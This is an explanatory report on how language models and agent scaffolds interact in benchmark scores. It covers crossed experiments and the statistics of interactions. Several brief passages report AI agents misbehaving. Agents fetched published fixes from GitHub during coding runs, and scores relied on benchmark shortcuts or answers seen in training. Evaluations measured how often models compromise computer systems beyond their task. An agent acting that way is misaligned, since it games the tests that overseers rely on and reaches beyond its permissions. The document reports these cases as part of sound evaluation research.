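# How models and scaffolds interact in AI agents, and why their contributions to progress do not simply add up

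## Models, scaffolds and interactions

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, acting on something outside itself, such as a code repository or a web browser, and responding to the results. Most current agents have two parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained language model at a stated reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text it generates to work through a problem before it answers. The scaffold is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control loop that repeatedly calls the model.

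Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading. A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, though readers often attribute it to the model alone. The score can sometimes be split cleanly into a contribution from each, but often it can't, because the gain from a better scaffold depends on which model it is used with. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction.

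A scaffold is also called a "harness". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, note that some authors use both terms, with "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it. The distinction is hard to maintain because the software keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list during the run. Here, "scaffold" covers both, meaning everything in the agent except the model. This definition by exclusion works about as well as any, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) borrows a version of it, "If you're not the model, you're the harness," from V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain.

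The same notes give the popular equation "agent = model + harness" and conclude from it that a system can be improved either by training the model, which changes its parameters, or by reworking the scaffold, which does not. The plus sign means that an agent consists of these two parts, which is a much weaker claim than that their contributions to its score add up.

### One step of an agent

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produces a reply, but nothing in that process opens a file or runs a program. The model can write a command, but *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that proposing an action does not execute it. The scaffold has to check the command, run it, collect the result and sometimes reject or repair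 what the model wrote.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes Terminus 2, a simple scaffold for command-line work. Suppose the task is to fix a program that won't compile. Terminus 2 puts the current terminal output into the model's context, the text the model receives as input. The model replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, some commands and a flag for whether the task is complete. Terminus 2 sends the commands to a terminal session inside an isolated container. The compiler prints a new error, which goes into the next context, and the loop repeats.

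*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, describes the loop in general form. A scaffold consists of three procedures, C, U and T. The state is everything the system currently holds: history, files, plan and remaining budget. Until T ends the loop, each step runs as follows.

1. C builds a context from the state.
2. The model produces an action, drawn from its distribution of possible replies to that context.
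3. U executes the action, collects the result and updates the state.

The model appears only once in this loop, but its input is whatever C built and its output is only useful if U can handle it, so the model and scaffold can interact at both points. Wang and colleagues built a test scaffold with a switch that hid the task tools behind a search function, so that the model had to look up a tool and then call it through a special command. In 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculation tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with publicly available weights, found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the call. The model recovered and scored the same as it did with the switch off, but used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are also public, lost accuracy on all four of the study's task groups when the switch was on. The switch might not have hurt a model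 with different calling habits.

Models and scaffolds are also less separate than their definitions suggest. Gertler and colleagues observe that developers do some of a model's later training with particular scaffolds. The model can therefore learn habits that suit one scaffold, so a specification of either part should name the other.

### Scores, cells and benchmarks

A cell is one model in one scaffold on a stated set of tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents, lists the scaffold and the model in separate columns, which makes its cells easy to identify. In two cells for one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 51.1% of tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 35.6% in a general-purpose one. At a higher reasoning-effort setting, the figures were 42.2% and 33.3%, so the definition of a model has to include the setting.

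Five benchmarks recur in the research on models and scaffolds:

- SWE-bench Verified: the agent must change the code of a real open-source project to resolve a reported issue, and hidden tests check the change.
- CORE-Bench: the agent must reproduce the computational results of a published scientific paper from its code and data.
- GAIA: the agent must answer questions of the sort people put to a general assistant, in graded levels of difficulty. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used the first two levels.
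- tau-bench: the agent must deal with the requests of a simulated customer, for instance of a shop or an airline. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), another language model played the customer.
- Terminal-Bench: the agent must finish a whole job at the command line, such as configuring a system or training a model.

Absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified mean less than they did, though the benchmark can still be informative for comparing scaffolds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and the leading models it checked had seen some of the problems and answers in training.

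### Why people want to divide the credit

In practice, a team with a disappointing agent can change the model or rework the scaffold, and wants to know which is the better use of its money and effort. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists situations where this question comes up: picking a scaffold for an existing model, upgrading the model inside an existing agent, and moving a working agent to a new application. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that a scaffold is cheaper and faster to revise than a model, and that most research groups could not afford to train a model with frontier mathematical ability.

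Around Christmas 2025, many engineers noticed that agents had become much more useful. Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), discussed that winter in *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode of the technology podcast Unsupervised Learning. He said three things had changed: the scaffold, "a little" of the post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves), and the underlying pre-trained models (the product of the long first phase of training on text). The result, he said, "felt like a big jump which is not that easy to pin down" (quoted in McAteer, 2026, *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*).

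Two of Kaiser's three changes belong to the model and one to the scaffold. Since they came at about the same time, a comparison of agents before and after that winter measures their combined effect. McAteer's own explanation is that models and scaffolds improved together and that the jump came from the combination, which is a claim about an interaction. Testing it would require running the new models in the old scaffolds and the old models in the new scaffolds, and checking whether the two separate gains add up to less than the joint gain.

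### The additive model and what it leaves out

The simplest description of a table of scores is the additive model:

score = constant + model term + scaffold term

The constant is the average of all the cells. A model's term is its average score across the scaffolds minus the constant, and a scaffold's term is its average score across the models minus the constant. If this description is exact, switching from one scaffold to another changes every model's score by the same number of points. A factor's main effect is the change in score from changing that factor, averaged over the levels of the other factor.

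Real tables rarely fit exactly, and a fourth term takes up the slack:

score = constant + model term + scaffold term + interaction term

Wang and colleagues use this equation but add a term for variation between repeated runs of the same cell. In *Factorial ANOVA 2*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft compute a cell's interaction term by subtracting its row and column averages from its score and adding back the overall average. When every interaction term is zero, the row and column averages are enough to reconstruct the whole table. With the interaction term included, the equation fits any table, so the term measures how far a score is from the additive description but explains nothing by itself.

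With two models, A and B, and two scaffolds, old and new, a single number captures the interaction. It is the difference between two differences:

interaction = (B in new − B in old) − (A in new − A in old)

The first bracket is what the new scaffold does for B, the second what it does for A. Rearranging the four scores gives (B in new − A in new) − (B in old − A in old), which is the same number. So "the new scaffold helps B more than it helps A" and "B's lead over A is larger in the new scaffold" are one fact in two wordings. Nothing in the arithmetic assigns that fact to the scaffold or to the model, and most of the trouble with dividing credit starts there. (In a two-by-two table, the interaction term of each cell is a quarter of this number, with a plus or a minus sign. Papers report either quantity, so it pays to check which.)

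### Three invented tables

The scores below are made up, in percent of tasks solved, and free of noise. In the first table the additive model holds.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from new scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | +10 |

The new scaffold adds 10 points for each model, so the interaction is 10 − 10 = 0. The constant is 55, the model terms are −10 for A and +10 for B, and the scaffold terms are −5 for the old scaffold and +5 for the new one, so B in the new scaffold scores 55 + 10 + 5 = 70. B is 20 points better than A whichever scaffold is used, so the comparison doesn't need to name one. The new scaffold is likewise 10 points better for either model. Someone who had run only the other three cells could have predicted B's score in the new scaffold by adding the 10 points that A gained to B's 60 in the old one.

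In the second table the new scaffold helps both models, but by different amounts.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from new scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Model B | 60 | 90 | +30 |

The three-cell prediction for B in the new scaffold is still 70. The actual score is 90, and the 20-point difference is the interaction. B beats A in either scaffold, and the new scaffold beats the old one with either model, but the sizes of these gaps vary. The main effect of the scaffold is 20 points, which is the average of a 10-point gain for A and a 30-point gain for B. B leads A by 20 points in the old scaffold and 40 in the new one. There is also no obvious way to divide a gain such as the 50 points between A in the old scaffold and B in the new one, because the scaffold contributes 10 points if it changes first and 30 if the model does.

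In *Interpreting the Results of a Factorial Experiment*, Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues (2023) call this pattern a spreading interaction. The term also covers cases where one of the effects is zero. Wang and colleagues report a probable example. When they removed the planning tool from their test scaffold, GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks fell by 18 points, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's did not change on average. The interaction is therefore about 18 points, but this estimate comes from only three repeats, and each model's change had a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points across them.

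The third table contains a crossover, an interaction strong enough to reverse which model, or which scaffold, scores higher.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from new scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The new scaffold raises A's score by 30 points, from 40 to 70, and lowers B's by 10, from 60 to 50, so the interaction is −10 − 30 = −40. B is the better model only in the old scaffold, and the new scaffold is better only for A. A claim that one model is better therefore needs to specify the scaffold, and a claim that one scaffold is better needs to specify the model. Suppose the only published scores were A's 40 in the old scaffold and B's 50 in the new one. A reader might conclude that B is the stronger model and buy it to run in the new scaffold, where A would have scored 70.

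Models A and B both average 55 across the two scaffolds, so the main effect of the model is zero, even though the choice of model matters by 20 points in either scaffold. Navarro and Foxcroft give a medical example of this problem. If one drug works only alongside one therapy and a second drug only alongside another, the two drugs may be equal on average, but no patient receives an average of two therapies. Likewise, nobody runs a model in an average of two scaffolds. Kelemen and colleagues recommend examining simple effects instead, meaning the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. In this table, the simple effects of the scaffold are the +30 and −10 in the last column.

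Another weakness of the scaffold's main effect is that it depends on which models the table includes. It is +10 here because the table has one model like A and one like B. With two more models that had B's scores, it would be zero, and with three more it would be negative. In the additive table, adding more models like A or B would not have changed the main effect, because the scaffold added 10 points to each model's score.

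A crossover can also reverse one ranking without reversing the other. If A scored 45 instead of 70 in the new scaffold, that scaffold would add 5 points to A and still take 10 from B. Neither scaffold would be better for both models, but B would still be the better model in both scaffolds. In practice, both rankings can reverse, as they did on CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in a scaffold called OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 did far worse in CORE-Agent than in OpenCode, although it had a higher reasoning-effort setting in OpenCode.

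## Deciding which comparison is wanted

Since a change of scaffold can reverse a ranking, "which model is better?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the scaffolds. People who ask it may want any of four comparisons:

- in one shared scaffold, with both models running in the same software
- on the average of several scaffolds, with every model running in all of them
- each in its native scaffold, the one that the model's own developer builds for it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI
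- each in its best scaffold, meaning whichever one gives that model its highest score

If the contributions of model and scaffold added exactly, the choice of comparison would hardly matter. One model's lead over another would be the same in any shared scaffold, on average across scaffolds, and with each model in its best scaffold, which would be the same one for both. Only the native comparison could give a different result, because it puts the two models in different scaffolds.

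### Four comparisons from one set of scores

The CORE-Bench scores that Nadgir and colleagues published are enough for all four comparisons. Their version of the benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks: 16 from medical science, 13 from computer science and 10 from the social sciences. The agent gets each paper's code and data and a README file, but no other setup instructions. Nadgir and colleagues made this version after reading agents' logs from the hardest level of the original benchmark, where they found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20.

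Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each ran in three scaffolds: CORE-Agent, which is specific to this kind of task; OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding; and the model's native scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold | Reasoning setting | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | none | 39 | 100% | 91.0–100% |
| Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | none | 32 | 82.1% | 67.3–91.0% |
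| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | adaptive | 36 | 92.3% | 79.7–97.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent | medium | 20 | 51.3% | 36.2–66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | high | 33 | 84.6% | 70.3–92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | low | 36 | 92.3% | 79.7–97.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | medium | 37 | 94.9% | 83.1–98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | high or extra high | 38 | 97.4% | 86.8–99.5% |

The leader changes with the comparison:

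| Comparison | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared scaffold: CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% | Opus 4.6, by 19 tasks |
| Shared scaffold: OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% | GPT-5.4, by 1 task |
| Average of those two | 91% | 68% | Opus 4.6, by 23 points |
| Native scaffolds | 92.3% | 92.3–97.4% | GPT-5.4, by 1 or 2 tasks (a tie at low effort) |
| Best scaffolds | 100% | 97.4% | Opus 4.6, by 1 task |

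Only one of these results is well supported, which is that Opus 4.6 does far better than GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent. The 95% intervals show the range of underlying success rates that would fit each score on just 39 tasks. The two models' intervals are far apart in CORE-Agent, but they overlap heavily in the OpenCode, native and best-scaffold comparisons, where the leads are one or two tasks. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equal, but a one-task lead in OpenCode is a poor reason to prefer GPT-5.4. The 23-point gap in the average comes entirely from CORE-Agent.

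The reasoning settings are unequal too. Opus 4.6 ran with reasoning off in both shared scaffolds, including OpenCode, where GPT-5.4 led it by one task. GPT-5.4 scored 33 points higher in OpenCode than in CORE-Agent, and its higher reasoning effort in OpenCode could explain some of that gain, though probably not much. At medium effort in both, GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent, while raising the effort from low to extra high within Codex CLI gained it only two tasks. Still, effort might matter more in a scaffold where the model fails half the time.

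CORE-Agent also had five hours per task and one retry, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes and three retries. The 45-minute limit may have decided the native comparison, and Opus 4.6 might have caught up with more time. Nadgir and colleagues classified seven failures in Claude Code, across Opus 4.6 and the older Opus 4.5, and three in Codex CLI. Five of the Claude Code failures were timeouts, and none of the Codex CLI failures were. In one of the timeouts, Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer.

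### Who needs which comparison

A developer who already has a scaffold and wants a model for it needs the shared comparison, run in that scaffold. Someone maintaining an agent built on CORE-Agent should choose Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4's score in Codex CLI is irrelevant unless they are willing to switch scaffolds. The comparison doesn't measure how the models would do in other scaffolds, so GPT-5.4's 51.3% in CORE-Agent would be a badly misleading estimate of how well it can reproduce papers.

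The average is for people who don't know where a model will run, such as a developer about to release a model's weights to the public, or a researcher who wants to say something about models that isn't tied to one product. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the scaffolds and their weights. Suppose CORE-Agent gets a share w of the weight and OpenCode gets the rest. Opus 4.6's average lead, in tasks, is then

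19w − (1 − w) = 20w − 1

which is positive whenever w is above 5%. Opus 4.6 therefore wins under almost any mixture of these two scaffolds. But for a user who will never touch CORE-Agent w is zero, and GPT-5.4 is one task ahead.

A buyer choosing between finished products needs the native comparison, because the buyer will get the model and its scaffold as a package. Because it compares whole packages, the result can't show whether the better package has the better model. It can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where it ran about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter of the output tokens. A buyer will also care about cost. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort matched GPT-5.4 at high effort, which scored 97.4%, and cost roughly 60%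 less.

A safety evaluator often wants to estimate the most a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. This requires the best scaffold, because anyone trying to misuse the model can look for one that works. A low score in an unsuitable scaffold would be falsely reassuring. For example, an evaluator who tried only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could do about half of the CORE-Bench tasks.

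A model's score with the best scaffold tried can understate what the model can do, because a better scaffold may not have been built yet. It can also overstate it, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, and more runs give more chances of a lucky score. In this dataset, GPT-5.4 had ten runs (some with different numbers of subagents, helper agents that the main agent can start) and Opus 4.6 had three. An evaluator could also pick the best scaffold separately for each task. Nadgir and colleagues calculated that GPT-5.4 would reach 100% that way, which would erase Opus 4.6's lead, but nobody could make those picks without knowing the results in advance.

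If the evaluator wants to know how a deployed product tends to behave, the native scaffold is the right one. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how often its models compromise computer systems outside the scope of their task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower in a production scaffold with its system prompt than in OpenAI's research setup. The figure is specific to one evaluation, but a difference that large means an evaluator can't infer a product's behaviour from tests in a research scaffold.

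### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

All four comparisons require agreement on what counts as the model. In 2026 OpenAI and ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs AI benchmarks, disagreed about what counted as the model on ARC-AGI-3. In this benchmark, an agent plays unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently the agent uses its actions compared with human players.

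ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

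| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the adapter added 36 points and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332. The scaffold and reasoning setting also interact strongly, since changing the setting moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard scaffold but by about 3 with the adapter. Small differences here mean little because ARC Prize's policy is to base each score on a single run, but noise could not plausibly explain the gap between the columns.

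OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why these features matter, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

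OpenAI argues that model evaluations should include these features because it trains its models to work with them and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. On that view, the standard scaffold tests a model with part of its memory missing. The retained reasoning is also the model's own output, so the adapter adds no outside knowledge of the games.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. In statements quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings that are open to every API user. The Decoder reported a test that gives good reason to exclude benchmark-specific scaffolds. In a hand-crafted scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The provider adapter,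 by contrast, contains nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3.

One argument against counting the adapter as part of the model is that it makes models harder to compare. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because it gives every provider's model the same interface. With adapters, each provider brings its own features, which Chollet called "a potential parity issue", though an acceptable one if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard scaffold, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down, a skill that the adapter makes much less necessary. The reasoning state is also hidden, even from ARC Prize, so outsiders can't check what the adapter carried over.

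The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. This argument seems weaker, because the article also acknowledges that any developer can call the features the adapter uses. A common interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features the interface for Claude models already offered.

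This report counts the adapter as part of the scaffold because it determines what goes into the model's context. This is a convention that cannot be proved right from the scores. A buyer who will only ever use GPT-6 Astra with these settings on could reasonably treat them as part of the model. The 36 points would then measure how much an unsuitable test lowered the model's score, and would not count as a gain from a scaffold.

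The boundary between model and scaffold has to stay in the same place on both sides of a comparison. The Next Web reports that many outlets, including itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the higher score came from the adapter and the lower one from the standard scaffold. In the standard scaffold the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol isn't directly comparable with the 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games and ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on an unpublished set. Newer scores need the same care. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached it with a provider adapter.

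### What a comparison has to record

Readers can distinguish such cases only if those who publish scores also describe the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard specification with eight components. They chose each component because it recurs across systems, can fail independently, and can plausibly change an agent's capability, safety, auditability or cost.

| Component | What it covers | Example of something to record |
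| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up a task, orders its actions and stops | The number of subagents allowed in Codex CLI |
| Context and memory | What the model can see and what persists between steps | Whether private reasoning survives from one action to the next |
| Tool and action interfaces | The available actions, and how the model's output becomes an action | Whether the agent can run code during an ARC-AGI-3 game |
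| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | Any advice about the benchmark's format |
| Sandboxing | Enforced limits on files, networks and processes | The full file and web access that agents had on CORE-Bench v1.1 |
| Permission model | Which actions are automatic, need approval or are forbidden | Claude Code's "allow", "deny" and "ask" rules |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and logs of what happened | Automatic tests that run before the agent finishes |
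| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Time limits, retries and saved checkpoints | CORE-Agent's five hours and one retry, against 45 minutes and three |

Some of these are distinct even though they look similar. Sandboxing and permissions, for example, both restrict what an agent can do, but an agent in a sandbox that works perfectly can still delete files in its own workspace that it had no permission to delete. If a report mentions only a "security layer", readers can't tell which of the two protections the scaffold has.

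The specification also requires the scaffold's name and exact version, the model and its settings, and a list of the parts that may change. With the version, a reader could spot a problem like the one with GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI. Each run also needs a record of its starting configuration, any material changes, and its final state. These records matter most for agents that edit their own tools or instructions while they work, because the scaffold may be different by the end of the task.

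Even a short version of this record makes a claim much easier to interpret. "GPT-5.4 scores 97.4% on CORE-Bench" could be mistaken for a fact about the model alone, so it is clearer to write "GPT-5.4 at high effort, in Codex CLI 0.122 with a limit of 45 minutes per task, solved 38 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1". From the longer version, a developer with a different scaffold can also see that the result may not carry over.

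Companies may resist disclosure, since a detailed description of a scaffold can expose design choices they regard as trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues reply that a public record needn't contain source code or private prompts, and they suggest that leaderboards could require disclosure for entry and institutional buyers could require it for purchase. They concede that their evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents, so the list may need changes for other kinds of work. A full record shows how two scaffolds differ, but it takes an experiment to find out which of the differences changed the score.

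## Running a crossed experiment and testing for an interaction

The natural way to test for an interaction is a crossed, or factorial, design, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. The smallest version has two models and two scaffolds, which makes four combinations. The scaffolds can be different products, or one product with a single component switched on and off. Comparing products is more useful to a buyer, but switching one component shows much more clearly what caused a change in the score.

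### Setting up the runs

The choice of models and scaffolds depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a new scaffold will still help after a model upgrade needs to test the current model and its likely successor in both the old and new scaffolds. A wider selection can change the conclusion. The first version of a Shandong University study ran five models in three scaffolds, and the only clear effect of a scaffold on accuracy was a drop with OpenCode (described in Dickson, 2026, *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*). The current version, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), added two models, and with one of them OpenCode beat a rival scaffold by 14 points on hard tasks.

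The next step is to hold everything else constant, including the tasks, version numbers, reasoning effort, step and time limits, and network access. An uncontrolled difference in any of these can easily have a larger effect than the one under study. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from GitHub. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so web access would also have distorted comparisons between models. Liu and Han discarded the runs and blocked the network.

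Models can also change unexpectedly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers swap a model's weights without changing its name, and that its software for calling models did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning.

Scaffolds can't be equal in every respect, because the experiment is meant to test their differences. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports a fully crossed experiment on coding agents in which one scaffold ran without its regression-test phase, so its results may not apply to the scaffold as released. Liu and Han gave their scaffolds the same limit of 300 steps, left most other settings as shipped, and checked the inequalities that remained. For example, with one model, OpenCode had a limit of 5,760 seconds per hard task, while Claude Code had 36,000. When OpenCode got the longer limit, its 12 timeouts disappeared, but it passed only 32 of 89 attempts, up from 31.

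Experimenters should then run each combination of model and scaffold on all the tasks more than once. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and Han's three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on 445 tasks. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line, scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant, so someone who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect that the combined results did not support.

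Before looking at the results, the experimenter should write down which interaction they will test. A grid of three models and four scaffolds contains 18 different two-by-two tables, and Liu and Han's grid of seven models and three scaffolds contains 63. At the usual 5% threshold, 18 tests on pure noise produce about one false alarm on average. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found no clear average advantage for either scaffold in two comparisons on 80 tasks, but found that the scaffold's effect varied with the kind of workload. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least that strong if only chance were at work, was 0.003. But Arjmandi had chosen how to split the workloads after seeing the data, and so presented the pattern as a hypothesis for a new experiment to test.

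### From results to an interval

The calculation has four steps.

1. Apply the interaction formula, (B in new − B in old) − (A in new − A in old), to each task separately. Each score is now the share of repeated runs that passed. If B solves a task in two of three runs in the new scaffold and never in the old one, while A always solves it in both, the task's value is 2/3.
2. Average these values over the tasks. This gives the interaction.
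3. Bootstrap over tasks to get an interval. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, keeping all the results for a task together, and recompute the average. Liu and Han do this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the 95% interval.
4. Correct for the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of k p-values by k, the next smallest by k − 1, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. In the misleading second run above, a p-value of 0.008 became 0.024 because there were three pairs of scaffolds.

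An alternative to many small tests is a single test of whether the gap between two scaffolds varies across models. Liu and Han use Cochran's Q, which measures how many standard errors each model's gap is from the weighted average gap, then adds up the squares of those distances. A total too large to be explained by chance is evidence of an interaction, but it doesn't identify which model is responsible.

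Testing the scaffold's effect on each model separately and finding that only one result is significant does not establish an interaction, because two nearly identical effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models worked through chains of 20 coding requests, first in mini-SWE-agent and then in three other scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash completed clearly fewer chains in all three, while seven of the nine intervals for the other models included zero. That pattern alone would be weak evidence of an interaction. The sizes of the changes are more convincing. In Codex CLI, GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29 points, while the other models stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores. The interaction in that scaffold is therefore at least 24 points, but this estimate needs its own interval.

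### Why interactions are hard to detect

Suppose each of the four cells succeeds on about 70% of tasks, and for the moment suppose the cells are independent, as if each had run on its own random sample of n tasks. A single attempt has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a cell's score has variance 0.21/n. The interaction adds and subtracts four such scores, and variances add whether the scores are added or subtracted:

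standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 0.21/n) = √(0.84/n)

The standard error of the interaction is 4.1 points with 500 tasks and 13 points with 50. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction at the 5% threshold, an experiment needs one of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 11 or 12 points with 500 tasks and 36 points with 50.

The scaffold's main effect is easier to measure than the interaction because it is the average of the two differences in the interaction formula, so its standard error is half as large. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many tasks as detecting a main effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half the size of the main effect.

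Running the cells on the same tasks helps because some tasks are easier than others for every cell, and subtracting one cell's results from another's removes this shared difficulty. The size of the benefit depends on how repeatable the results are. In one of Liu and Han's cells that scored about 70%, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. If a task has success probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so q(1 − q) must average about 0.065 across tasks. This is the run-to-run part of the total variance, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The remaining 0.145, more than two-thirds, comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Pairing by task removes this part if the four cells share those differences completely.

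Repeated runs shrink only the run-to-run part. Three runs per cell divide it by three.

| Design | Standard error, 50 tasks | Standard error, 500 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent cells, one run | 13.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Same tasks, one run, best case | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Same tasks, three runs, best case | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |

The best case assumes that the interaction is the same on every task, which is unlikely. Suppose the new scaffold doesn't change A's results, but takes B from always failing to always succeeding on 10% of tasks, and from always succeeding to always failing on 5%. The interaction averages 5 points, but it is +100 points on some tasks, −100 on others and 0 on most. This variation alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points with 500 tasks, or 5.4 with 50. Adding tasks is the only way to reduce this error, because repeated runs on the same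 tasks don't affect it.

Many experiments are too small to test for an interaction. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds with the same model, and the intervals for all but the largest difference included zero. According to Liu and Han, that experiment ran each of 50 tasks once per cell. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the HarnessTax study used three attempts per task but only 30 tasks from each benchmark.

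A larger experiment can be cheap. Running 500 tasks three times in each of four cells takes 6,000 attempts. Liu and Han's attempts at hard coding tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 each at list prices, so 6,000 would cost about $2,400.

### The tau-bench grid

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a small crossed experiment on tau-bench's retail tasks. Three models each ran in the benchmark's four scaffolds, attempting the same 15 tasks once per scaffold. In the tool-calling scaffold, the model uses the provider's structured format for actions. Few-shot adds worked examples. In act and react, the model writes its actions as text, and react also prompts the model to reason before each action. The table shows the number of tasks solved, converted from the published averages.

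| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Sonnet's lead over Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| react | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

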